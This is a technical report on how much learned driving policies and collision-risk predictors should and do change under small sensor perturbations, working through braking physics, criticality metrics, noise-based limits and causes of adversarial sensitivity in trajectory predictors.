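# Sensitivity of learned driving policies and risk predictors to small perturbations in observations

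## What driving policies and risk predictors do, and what counts as a small perturbation

Automated vehicles use machine-learned models to estimate what is happening on the road and to choose how to drive. The inputs to these models are never exact. A radar reading may be off by a few decimetres, a camera image contains noise, and an estimate of another car's speed lags behind its true speed. Engineers therefore need to know how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A large change is sometimes a defect and sometimes correct, because half a metre can determine whether a collision happens. Some models have the opposite defect and hardly respond to a real hazard.

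### From sensors to steering

The older way of building an automated vehicle, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), divides the work among separate programs, each of which passes its result to the next. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sensors collect data, and a localisation layer combines these data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception software detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where the objects will move over the next several seconds; a learned model that does this is called a trajectory predictor. Planning software produces a path for the ego vehicle (the one the system is driving), and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some designs add a safety filter, a separate component that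 checks commands and overrides any that are unsafe.

An engineer can inspect the numbers that each module in this chain passes to the next, which helps in tracing where a small error entered. But errors can compound from one module to the next (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*). Developers also tune each module for its own target, such as detection precision, instead of for safe driving.

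The alternative is an end-to-end system, which Chen and colleagues define as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data as input and outputs a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how the output changes with each input value. Developers use this property to train the network, and testers can use it to calculate sensitivity. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small network from 1988 that steered using a camera and a laser range finder. Nebot and Berrio Perez place the commercial turning point in 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Several end-to-end systems still produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects, but train all the parts together.

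In either design, a driving policy is a learned function from observations to driving commands or a planned path. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, developers commonly train the network first to copy human drivers, then use reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward, largely in simulation) to improve it on rare and dangerous situations.

The state is what is true of the scene, and the observation is what the sensors and estimators report about it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of receiving observation x in state s as O(x|s). A measurement error changes x but not s. A pedestrian who steps forward changes s, and also changes x if the sensors detect the movement. Observations vary greatly in size. A camera-based policy receives millions of pixel values. For following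 another car, a handful of numbers such as speed, relative speed and headway distance is often enough, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the research of 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, which add a language model to the path from camera to command. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) gives one motive for the change, which is that earlier end-to-end networks offered no principled way to inspect their reasoning or direct them with explicit instructions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the design to a = H(F(x)). F is a large vision-language model that merges the inputs x (images, text and the vehicle's own motion) into one internal representation, and H is an output stage, or head, that converts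 the representation into an action a. The action can be a list of future positions (waypoints), a profile of speed and curvature, direct values for steering, throttle and brake, or text. Some heads instead score candidate paths and select the best. For these, the decision margin, which is the gap between the best score and the next best, determines how far the scores must shift before the output switches to another path.

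*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model of this kind. It uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion to generate a short written explanation of the driving decision, followed by 64 waypoints at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the last stage of the Alpamayo design, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into accelerations and curvatures. Two runs on identical images can therefore give slightly different paths, so measuring the effect of a perturbation requires fixing the noise or averaging over many runs.

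Computation also takes time. NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output on the road, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that a conventional vision-language model with billions of parameters needs several seconds per run on the Orin-X chips in many current cars. The Chinese carmaker XPENG reports that it sped up its seven-camera model by as much as 40 times by redesigning the model and the software that runs it.

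### What a risk predictor outputs

A risk predictor is a learned function that estimates how likely or how near a collision is. It does not drive the car, but its output can be used to warn the driver, decide whether to hand over control, or plan a path. The simplest measure of nearness is time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed. A car moving at 15 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 30 m away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. This measure does not account for braking or steering.

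A collision probability can take account of both, but only once somebody has specified how the car will be driven. The clearest formal treatment comes from Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, who treat risk estimation as policy evaluation, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose the ego vehicle drives by a policy π. Assign a reward of 1 to the moment at which it collides and 0 to every other moment, and end the episode at the collision. The total reward of an episode is then 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. Averaged over all the ways in which the scene could unfold, the total equals the probability of a crash:

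V^π(s) = E[total reward | start in s, drive by π] = P(collision within the time horizon | s, π)

In reinforcement learning, V^π(s) is the value of the policy π in state s. Here a high value means high risk, whereas a high value is usually good. Risk defined this way depends on both the scene and the driver. The same gap is more dangerous with an inattentive driver, so two predictors that assume different drivers can give different risks for the same scene and both be right.

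No formula gives this probability for realistic traffic, so Wulfe and colleagues simulated each scene many times and took the fraction of runs that ended in a collision. One experiment used 100 runs per scene. With that many runs, the estimate of a true 10% risk has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so part of any difference in estimated risk between two neighbouring scenes is sampling noise. They then trained a neural network on the estimates with the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. In the car, the network replaces the simulations because there is no time to run them.

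Risk predictors are harder to train on real recordings, because US drivers have only about two collisions per million vehicle miles. The highway data that Wulfe and colleagues used contained no collisions, so they trained the network to predict whether time to collision would fall below 3.0 seconds instead. This is useful only to the extent that close approaches correlate with actual crashes.

Other risk predictors give each frame of dashcam video an accident score between 0 and 1 and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RiskProp* that developers usually train these models by labeling every frame of an accident video 1 and every frame of a safe video 0, and giving the early frames exponentially less weight. They object that danger grows at different rates, slowly when a driver is distracted and abruptly when a pedestrian appears. Their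 method attaches fixed labels only to the collision frame and a much earlier starting frame, and uses the model's score for the next frame as the target for the current one. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, replace the single score with a series of scores, one for an accident at each tenth of a second from 0.1 to 2.0 seconds ahead. Scores trained in any of these ways depend on the choice of labels and weights and need not be probabilities, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 may cross the alert threshold even though the chance of a crash has not doubled.

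### Sensitivity and the size of a perturbation

Sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. For a very small change, it is the model's derivative at that input. Time to collision, T = d/v for a gap d and a speed v, is a simple example. At 30 m and 15 m/s, T rises by 1/v, or 0.067 seconds, for each extra metre of gap, and falls by d/v², or 0.13 seconds, for each extra metre per second of speed.

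A derivative holds only at one point. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound over a whole region of inputs:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y in the region

With the gap fixed at 30 m and the speed ranging from 5 to 20 m/s, T is steepest at 5 m/s, where it changes by 1.2 seconds per m/s, nine times the rate at 15 m/s. If the region extends down to standstill, T has no finite Lipschitz constant. An output that jumps, such as a switch between "brake" and "do not brake", has none either. A large Lipschitz constant therefore means that the output is steep somewhere in the region, which may be far from the car's current gap and speed.

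Testers define "small" with a perturbation set, which is the set of changes to the observation that a test allows, including their maximum size. For state inputs, the limits have physical units, such as 0.5 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the speed. Because metres and metres per second can't be added, the tester has to set a separate limit for each quantity or divide each change by a typical sensor error for that quantity before combining them.

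For images, the usual limit is on the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary images store the brightness of each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A dashcam frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 2.8 million of these values. The limit is easy to state and enforce, but it does not measure whether a change matters for driving. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth exceeds the limit without changing anything important. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night, however, may differ from the background by fewer than 8 steps, so a change within the limit could erase them.

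Perturbations also differ in where they come from. Random perturbations are noise drawn without regard to the model. Natural ones are changes that roads and hardware produce, such as rain, glare or a camera knocked slightly out of line. Adversarial ones are found by optimisation. Schott and colleagues explain that the attacker searches all altered inputs x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε for the one that changes the output most. Another version searches for the smallest alteration that changes the output at all. Random noise gives evidence about typical behaviour, while an adversarial search gives evidence about the worst case. However, the worst case may be an image that no camera would ever record, and failing to find a harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists.

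Whether the model's actions affect its later inputs also determines what a test can reveal. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded inputs regardless of its output, and the tester compares its planned path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the model's actions change its next input, so a small deviation can grow or die out. Chen and colleagues recommend closed-loop testing where a realistic simulator is available, partly because an open-loop score penalises any sensible manoeuvre that the human driver did not choose.

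He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, show how much open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. They removed the camera image from a vision-language-action model's input, leaving only a text prompt with the car's own recent motion. In the open-loop test, the average path error rose from 0.311 m to 0.333 m, or 7.1%. In closed-loop crash scenarios, the safety score fell by 14.6%, and in one scene with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the car slowed down with the image but drove on without it. The study tested only one model, which drove poorly even with the image, colliding in 76.6% of the scenarios. Even so, the open-loop error changed so little without the image that a good open-loop score is weak evidence that a policy responds to what is in front of it.

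### Justified and unjustified responses

Physical sensitivity is sensitivity that a correct model would also show, because the outcome depends on the small difference. For example, a car can pass between a parked lorry and a wall if the gap is ten centimetres wider than the car, but it will scrape if the gap is ten centimetres too narrow. A policy that switches from "go" to "stop" between those two widths is behaving correctly.

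A policy or predictor is brittle if its output changes sharply when neither the scene nor the evidence about it has changed enough to justify that. For example, a brittle policy might brake hard on an empty road because of faint camera noise. Fog doesn't change the road but hides part of it, so a policy that slows down in fog is responding correctly to having less evidence.

A missing reaction is an output that barely changes when the scene changes in a way that matters. For example, a child steps off the kerb, but the planned path still runs through where she is standing.

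Research on image classifiers has drawn a similar contrast. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines the insensitive kind of failure as one where the label given by an oracle, which is always right, changes between two inputs but the classifier's label does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that defences against oversensitivity can make this failure worse. They altered images slightly, within limits where the defended models provably gave the same answer, and human labellers judged that the right answer had changed. Those models would therefore have passed a test that checks only whether the output stays the same.

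For images, people can serve as the oracle. People often disagree about the right response in traffic, but in a simple enough situation it can be calculated from mechanics. One example is a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane, with no room to steer around it. Once the system has detected the obstacle, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes act, and the car then slows by at most 8 m/s². The state is the gap and the speed, and the observation is the measured values of both. These figures are enough to determine whether the car can still stop, so an engineer can calculate how much a half-metre change in the gap matters before testing how a learned model responds to it.

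## Calculating how sensitive the traffic situation itself is

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the first thing to calculate is how hard it has to brake.

### Required braking

During the delay t before the brakes act, a car at speed v covers vt metres. This leaves d − vt metres of the gap d for braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate a stops in v²/(2a) metres, so it stops just in time if

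a = v² / (2(d − vt))

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use the same formula, with the closing speed in place of v, to calculate how hard a car would brake for an object that its sensors reported by mistake. With v = 15 m/s and t = 0.5 s, the car travels 7.5 m before it starts to slow down, and the formula gives these values:

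| Gap | Time to collision | Required braking | Extra braking if the gap is 1 m shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.0 s | 2.14 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.7 s | 3.46 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.0 s | 5.00 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |
| 22 m | 1.5 s | 7.76 m/s² | 0.57 m/s² |
| 21 m | 1.4 s | 8.33 m/s² | 0.67 m/s² |

At 40 m, losing a metre raises the required braking from 3.46 to 3.57 m/s², which makes little practical difference. At 22 m, losing a metre raises it from 7.76 to 8.33 m/s², and the brakes can deliver only 8. Writing b for this maximum and solving for the gap gives the limit distance d*, the shortest gap from which the car can still stop:

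d* = vt + v²/(2b) = 7.5 + 14.06 = 21.56 m

The car can therefore stop from 22 m, with 44 cm to spare, but not from 21.5 m.

Errors in the other quantities also move the limit. Each extra metre per second of speed adds t + v/b, or about 2.4 m, to d*. A speed error of 0.5 m/s shifts the limit by 1.2 m, more than twice the effect of a half-metre error in the gap. An extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.5 m, and a road surface that limits braking to 7 m/s² adds 2 m. Kaul and colleagues assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 m/s², which would put the limit at 15.75 m. A tester who calculates a reference value has to state these assumptions, because changing them can have a larger effect than the perturbation under test.

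Interval arithmetic can combine several measurement errors by carrying the smallest and largest possible value of each input through the formula. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) suggest this method in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, their review of formulas that measure how dangerous a traffic scene is, but leave applying it to others. In the running example, with errors of up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the required braking lies between 3.2 and 3.8 m/s² at a measured gap of 40 m, and between 6.9 and 8.7 m/s² at 22 m. For any measured gap between 19.9 and 23.3 m, we cannot tell from the measurements whether the car can stop. At 15 m/s, the car crosses that range in less than a quarter of a second.

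### Impact speed and severity

If the gap is shorter than d*, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

v_impact = √(v² − 2b(d − vt)) = √(2b(d* − d))

Westhofen and colleagues give the first form as part of a risk index for pedestrian crossings. In the second form, the impact speed grows as the square root of the missing distance. With b = 8 m/s², a car with 6 cm too little room to stop hits at about 1 m/s. It hits at 2 m/s if it is 25 cm short and at 4 m/s if it is a metre short, so the first 6 cm produce a quarter of the impact speed reached at one metre. The slope is infinite exactly at the limit distance, so a perfectly correct model of impact speed has no finite Lipschitz constant in any region that includes it.

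A model that outputs impact energy should behave differently, because energy depends on the square of the speed, which cancels the square root. A 1,500 kg car has 12 kilojoules more energy at impact for every metre it falls short, and this slope is the same at a shortfall of 1 cm as at 1 m.

The probability of death is flatter still near the limit. Westhofen and colleagues cite a formula by Joksch that puts this probability at about (Δv/31.74)⁴ for collisions between two vehicles, where Δv is the change in speed of the occupant's vehicle during the collision, in metres per second. If the obstacle is a parked lorry that hardly moves, Δv is close to the impact speed. The formula then gives a 5% risk of death for a car that hits the lorry at 15 m/s without braking, but only about 1 in 4,000 for a car that brakes fully and needs one more metre to stop. If the car needs only 6 cm more, the risk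 is about one in a million. So in the same scene, a 6 cm error near the limit should visibly change a correct estimate of impact speed but leave a correct estimate of fatality risk almost unchanged. The tester therefore has to calculate the reference for the quantity that the model outputs.

### Time to collision and other criticality metrics

A criticality metric is a formula that scores the danger of a traffic scene. The most common one is time to collision, the gap d divided by the closing speed v. Its sensitivity to speed, d/v², is largest when the obstacle is far away and the car is closing on it slowly, which is when the danger is lowest. Suppose the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is measured as 1 m/s, with an error of up to 0.5 m/s. The true time to collision is then between 20 and 60 seconds, and the car needs almost no braking in any of these cases. At a gap of 10 m and a closing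 speed of 10 m/s, the same error gives a range of only 0.95 to 1.05 seconds, and the car must brake hard in every case. A predictor whose estimated time to collision jumps by 20 seconds may therefore be responding correctly to a harmless scene. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing reciprocals, v/d, which range from 0.017 to 0.05 per second in the harmless scene and from 0.95 to 1.05 per second in the dangerous one.

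The same time to collision can also require very different braking at different speeds. For a stationary obstacle, substituting d = vT into the braking formula gives a = v/(2(T − t)). With T = 2 seconds and the half-second delay, a car must brake at 1.7 m/s² from 5 m/s, 5 m/s² from 15 m/s and an impossible 10 m/s² from 30 m/s. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of such metrics, gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a critical situation. This threshold works well at 15 m/s, where the car reaches its limit distance at a time to collision of 1.44 seconds. At 30 m/s, the car reaches its limit distance at 2.4 seconds, so a warning at 1.5 seconds comes too late.

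Kaul and colleagues found many such disagreements in recorded traffic. They examined vehicles that three detection systems had missed and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake for each. Of the 3,237 cases that required braking at more than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above 4 seconds, so a filter based on that threshold would have discarded them. But most of these cases were probably not real emergencies. The method used no lane information and counted any vehicle that could conceivably reach the car's path. About 90% of the missed cars with the highest braking demand were not in that path. These results show that the two metrics rank scenes differently, but not how often a filter based on time to collision would discard a real danger.

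Another weakness of time-based metrics is that a small change of direction can remove a vehicle from consideration entirely. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these metrics count only vehicles on a collision course as critical. Westhofen and colleagues describe this effect for time to brake, the time left before the driver must start braking. If another car turns very slightly and the motion model no longer predicts a collision, the metric jumps to infinity although the danger has hardly changed.

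The review calls this a lack of reliability. A metric is reliable if its value changes little between two scenes that differ only slightly in danger. The review uses "sensitivity" differently from this report, to mean the share of truly critical scenes that a metric identifies as critical. A metric that flags every scene has perfect sensitivity in that sense and a slope of zero. The review rates metrics on both properties, but mostly by expert judgement, because it found few measurements to cite. A worked example narrows 43 candidate metrics to 14 that suit a left turn across oncoming traffic. Time to collision is excluded because a simple motion model rarely predicts that two crossing cars will be in the same place at the same moment.

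Salah and colleagues likewise conclude that no single metric is valid everywhere. They cite a comparison in which time to collision calculated along a single line differed by roughly 20% from the value calculated with the vehicles' full outlines and headings, even for values below 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, a 20% error at the limit distance equals more than 4 m of gap, far more than a typical range error. They also warn that sensor noise can make a real conflict look like noise, or noise look like a real conflict. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, is less sensitive to errors in the measured paths. But it is known only after the event, so it can help evaluate a test but not warn a driver.

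A stable metric can still be wrong if it leaves out part of the physics. Both reviews list the proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by v²/(2b), with values above 1 considered safe. In the running example, a gap of 21 m gives 1.49, yet the car hits the obstacle at 3 m/s because the formula ignores the half-second delay. Dividing by d*, which includes the delay, gives 0.97.

### The limit that sensor noise sets

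If measurements were perfect and the car braked fully as soon as it could, the crash risk in the running example would be 0 for any gap above 21.56 m and 1 for any gap below it. A real sensor gives a measured gap o that differs from the true gap d, so the correct risk estimate is the fraction of all cases with that measurement in which the car cannot stop in time.

Suppose that the error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and that before the measurement every gap was equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After the measurement, the true gap follows a Gaussian distribution centred on o, again with standard deviation σ. The probability that it is below the limit distance is

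P(crash | o) = Φ((d* − o)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For σ = 0.5 m, the risk is 0.2% at a measured gap of 23 m, 19% at 22 m, 50% at the limit distance and 87% at 21 m. Differentiating with respect to o gives the height of the bell curve divided by σ. The curve is highest in the middle, at 1/√(2π) = 0.399, so the slope never exceeds

0.399/σ

With σ = 0.5 m, this is 0.8 per metre, so a 10 cm change in the measured gap can move the correct estimate by at most 0.08. Unless a predictor has other information about where the obstacle can be, an output change of 0.5 is far too sensitive for a measurement this imprecise.

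Uncertainty about speed further reduces how much a small change in the measured gap can change the risk. A standard deviation of 0.5 m/s in speed makes the limit distance uncertain by about 1.2 m. Combined with the range error, this gives a total standard deviation of about 1.3 m, so a 10 cm change in the measured gap can change the risk by at most 0.03.

Averaging repeated measurements makes the estimate more sensitive to a shift in all of them but less sensitive to a shift in one. Averaging four independent readings, corrected for the car's own movement, halves the error of the average. A 10 cm shift in all four readings can then move the estimate by up to 0.16. A 10 cm shift in one reading moves the average by 2.5 cm and the estimate by at most 0.04. Testers of a model that uses several frames should therefore calculate separate limits for perturbing one frame and perturbing all of them.

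The limit assumes the best possible use of the measurement, and a calibrated risk estimate may not obey it. An estimate is calibrated if, for example, a crash follows in 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% risk. A model that sorts gaps into "short" and "long" and reports each group's average crash rate is calibrated, but its output jumps at the boundary between the groups. The jump occurs because the model discards part of the measurement, since readings just above and just below the boundary provide almost the same evidence.

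There is an important exception to the 0.399/σ limit. Suppose that the obstacle can be in only one of two places, a distance D apart, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. An example is a barrier that road workers always set up at one of two fixed posts, giving a gap of either 20 m or 23 m. The car cannot stop in the first case and can in the second. Comparing how well the two positions explain the measurement gives

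P(crash | o) = 1 / (1 + exp(D(o − m)/σ²))

where m is the midpoint between the two positions. The slope is steepest at the midpoint, where it reaches D/(4σ²). With D = 3 m and σ = 0.5 m, this is 3 per metre, and 10 cm can move the correct estimate by 0.29 instead of 0.08. The reading itself is no more precise than before, but a small shift in it now changes the odds between two widely separated positions. A sharper response than 0.399/σ can thus be correct if a map or the rest of the scene restricts where the obstacle can be, and a tester needs to know what such information the model has.

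### From collision probability to expected severity

A probability of collision counts a 1 m/s bump and a 15 m/s crash equally. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, instead define risk as expected severity. They multiply the severity of each possible collision by the probability of that collision and add up the results:

R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz, over all z in which the two vehicles collide

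Here z contains the other vehicle's uncertain position, heading and speed, p is their probability density, and s is the severity. If s is constant, R equals the collision probability times that constant. Tolksdorf and colleagues' example uses Gaussian uncertainty and a severity based on kinetic energy. Different parts of the vehicles can have different severity functions, so a frontal impact can be assigned a different severity from a side impact.

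In the running example, a 1,500 kg car with a true gap of 22 m stops in time, so the impact energy is zero. If 22 m is instead the *measured* gap, with σ = 0.5 m, the expected energy is about 630 joules because the true gap may be below the limit distance. At a measured gap of 21.9 m, it rises to about 890 joules. The slope of this estimate never exceeds 12 kilojoules per metre, however precise the sensor becomes, whereas the maximum slope of collision probability grows without bound as σ shrinks. Expected energy is therefore a steadier output for a planner near the limit distance.

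To calculate the integral quickly, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, which take up slightly more space than the vehicle. This guarantees that the method never underestimates the collision probability, which is useful for planning a safe path. But checking whether a predictor is calibrated requires an unbiased reference, such as a large number of simulated runs. The method also assumes that the errors in position, heading and speed are independent and that the car knows its own motion exactly.

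Another approach uses recorded near misses. Salah and colleagues describe studies that use extreme value theory to fit a distribution to the most dangerous recorded encounters and extrapolate to collisions. These studies estimate the short-term crash risk on particular roads, which helps check whether predicted risks are about the right size. The estimates depend on the extrapolation, though, and do not directly show how much the risk in one scene should change when the gap changes by 10 cm.

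### Decisions that have to jump

Required braking and noisy risk estimates change gradually, so a model can follow them with a gradual output. Some steering decisions have to change abruptly. Suppose the obstacle now has a free lane on either side. A car far enough to one side should pass on that side. Somewhere in between, the steering command has to switch from left to right, because a compromise between the two would steer the car straight into the obstacle.

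In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag makes the argument with a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle. If the dog chooses its direction only from its current position and must reach the cat from every starting point, its choice must change abruptly between some neighboring positions. By a theorem of Milnor's, the set of starting points from which a continuous rule of motion leads stably to a single target must have the same topology as a plane without holes, and the obstacle makes a hole. Training or smoothing therefore cannot produce a continuous rule that brings the dog to the cat from everywhere.

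The later the car chooses a side, the larger the jump. Kaul and colleagues calculate the sideways acceleration needed to clear an obstacle as 2y/T², where y is the sideways distance still to cover and T is the time available after the delay. They assume that each vehicle is 1.8 m wide and the safety margin is 0.5 m, so a car heading for the middle of the obstacle has to move 2.3 m to one side. At 15 m/s, this takes about 1 m/s² in either direction from 40 m away and 4.9 m/s² from 22 m away, close to their maximum of 5 m/s². A tiny change in the measured position can reverse the direction, which changes the commanded acceleration by about 2 m/s² at 40 m and 9.8 m/s² at 22 m.

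However, the effort required hardly changes at the switching point. At 40 m, moving the car 10 cm sideways changes the sideways acceleration it needs by only 0.04 m/s². The command jumps because two different manoeuvres are almost equally good, so choosing the slightly worse one makes little difference. *A Model for Optimal Human Navigation with Stochastic Effects* (Parkinson, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) found similar jumps in a model of hikers crossing difficult terrain, where the best walking direction changes abruptly at places from which two routes are equally good. The paper also averaged 10,000 simulated walks around a wall, with random disturbances, and the average path went through the wall. This only illustrates why averaging routes can fail, because the disturbances were strong enough to push some of the simulated walkers into the wall.

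Sontag's argument justifies switching between two workable options when they are about equally good. It does not justify swerving on an empty road, switching to a side that another vehicle is blocking, or switching back and forth. Sontag warns that a rule with a jump is extremely sensitive to measurement errors near the jump. If the errors keep placing the car on the wrong side of the switching point, the command can alternate between left and right while the car continues towards the obstacle. Rules with memory, which keep to a chosen side for some minimum time, can prevent this.

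The argument also assumes that every starting point must lead to the goal. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, also considers a case without that requirement. A driver approaches a tree in the middle of the road and slows down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, stopping before reaching it if necessary. The car's behaviour can then depend continuously on its starting position without ever leading to a crash, but a car that starts almost exactly in line with the tree may stand in front of it for a long time before going left or right. A driving policy with continuous steering output therefore needs to slow down wherever its choice of side is unclear.

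Lamport argues that no physical device can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. His example is a driver at a railway crossing who must either cross before the train or wait. A driver who arrives early is on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives late is still on the near side. If the car's position at that moment depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times must leave the car on the track. Stopping whenever the choice is unclear does not solve the problem, because the driver then has to decide whether the choice is unclear. Random disturbances don't solve it either, since they are as likely to push a driver into indecision as out of it.

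The argument assumes continuity, which Lamport defends as a general feature of physical laws but does not prove. Buridan's Principle also shows only that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Lamport writes that nobody knows whether they happen at railway crossings once in an eon or once a year. In well-designed computer circuits, the probability that a decision is still unfinished falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes it negligible. Once a camera or radar has converted its signal into numbers, a program can compare two scores in a fixed time. If a driving policy hesitates noticeably or often between two options, its design or training is therefore a much more likely cause than Buridan's Principle.

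Neither argument applies to the original running example, in which the car has no room to steer. The car can brake at any rate between zero and 8 m/s², so it has no discrete choice to make, and the required braking rises continuously as the gap shrinks to the limit distance. Some emergency braking systems switch from no braking to full braking at a threshold, but their designers chose this behavior even though the situation doesn't require it.

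## Finding why a learned model responds sharply

A model may give very different outputs for two nearly identical observations when the calculation for the scene does not justify the difference. The tester then needs to find which part of the model or its training causes the jump, because the remedies differ. This usually means changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and measuring the response again. Several causes can act at once, so a change that removes only half of the response is still informative.

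### Many small input changes add up

For a small perturbation, the output of a differentiable model changes by roughly the sum of every input's change δ multiplied by its gradient g:

Δf ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

A risk predictor might take 500,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1 and each with a gradient of 0.00001. Changing one pixel by 8/255 would move the risk estimate by about 0.0000003. If every pixel changes by 8/255 in the direction that raises the estimate, the estimate rises by 500,000 × 0.00001 × 8/255, or about 0.157. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change is √500,000 × 0.00001 × 8/255, or about 0.0002.

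An aligned perturbation changes the estimate about 700 times as much as a random one. Running more random trials hardly narrows this gap, since the largest change in 1,000 trials would be only about 0.0007. A predictor can therefore look steady in a noise test even though an aligned perturbation of the same size per pixel would raise its estimate from 0.20 to 0.36.

With few inputs, the difference nearly disappears. The running example has only two inputs, the gap and the speed, and the worst combination is too short a gap with too high a speed. Random signs produce this combination in one trial out of four. Random testing is therefore far more informative for a model with a few state inputs than for one that uses images.

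*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this explanation for image classifiers. It showed that even a simple linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the high nonlinearity of neural networks. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls this one of the most widely accepted explanations but also reports the objection that linear classifiers do not always have the problem. Both can be true because, in the sum above, the number of inputs matters only if the gradients don't shrink in proportion. A model that averages 500,000 pixels gives each a weight of 1/500,000, so an aligned change of 8/255 in every pixel moves the average by only 8/255. In the risk predictor, the gradients add up to 5 instead of 1.

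One rival explanation in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help tell categories apart but can be altered by a small perturbation. The paper supports this by citing the finding that a classifier can learn from adversarial examples alone. This explanation is compatible with the one based on large total gradients, since training a network to use such patterns would tend to produce those gradients.

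To check for this cause, the tester calculates the gradient at the observation. The sum of its absolute values, multiplied by the perturbation limit, predicts the worst-case change. The tester then applies the aligned perturbation and compares the actual change with the prediction. If they match, accumulation explains the response. If the actual change is much larger, the model's output bends or jumps nearby, and the tester has to look for another cause. For risk scores close to 0 or 1, this check works better on the raw score, before the final stage squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, because the squeezing makes the gradient misleadingly small.

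### The latest position and speed pass straight through

Sometimes the sensitivity comes from a simple formula attached to the network. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) perturbed the inputs of two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, and measured the increase in the average distance between forecast and actual positions. Nearly all of the sensitivity was to the most recent position and velocity.

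The reason is the way in which the two models build a forecast. The network in Trajectron++ predicts control actions, and a motion model converts them into positions, starting from the latest position and velocity. AgentFormer forecasts positions relative to the latest one and adds that position back at the end. For a model of the first type, the forecast for t seconds ahead is roughly

p + vt + a learned correction

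where p is the latest position and v the latest velocity. An error of 0.5 m in p shifts the whole forecast by 0.5 m. An error of 0.5 m/s in v shifts the point four seconds ahead by 2 m, unless the learned correction happens to compensate.

Gibson and colleagues perturbed the recorded motion and report that mean error rose by about 17,200% for Trajectron++ and 12,600% for AgentFormer. These percentages mostly reflect the size of the perturbations, which were half of each input's range, or 40 m for position and 15 m/s for velocity. If a forecast is off by 0.4 m and then shifts by 40 m, its error grows about a hundredfold, or by some 10,000%. The finding about where the sensitivity lies is more useful, because the formula applies to small errors as well.

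Passing the whole error in a position reading on to the forecast is reasonable, rather than brittle, only if a tracking program has already smoothed the position. If the other car really is half a metre further ahead, the forecast should move by half a metre. But if only the latest reading is wrong, a predictor that used earlier readings well would move the forecast less.

The check is to perturb the network's inputs while keeping the starting point of the forecast at its original value. When Gibson and colleagues did this with Trajectron++, the model became most sensitive to the map image, a drawing of the surrounding roads. Perturbing it raised the median error by 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for the recorded motion.

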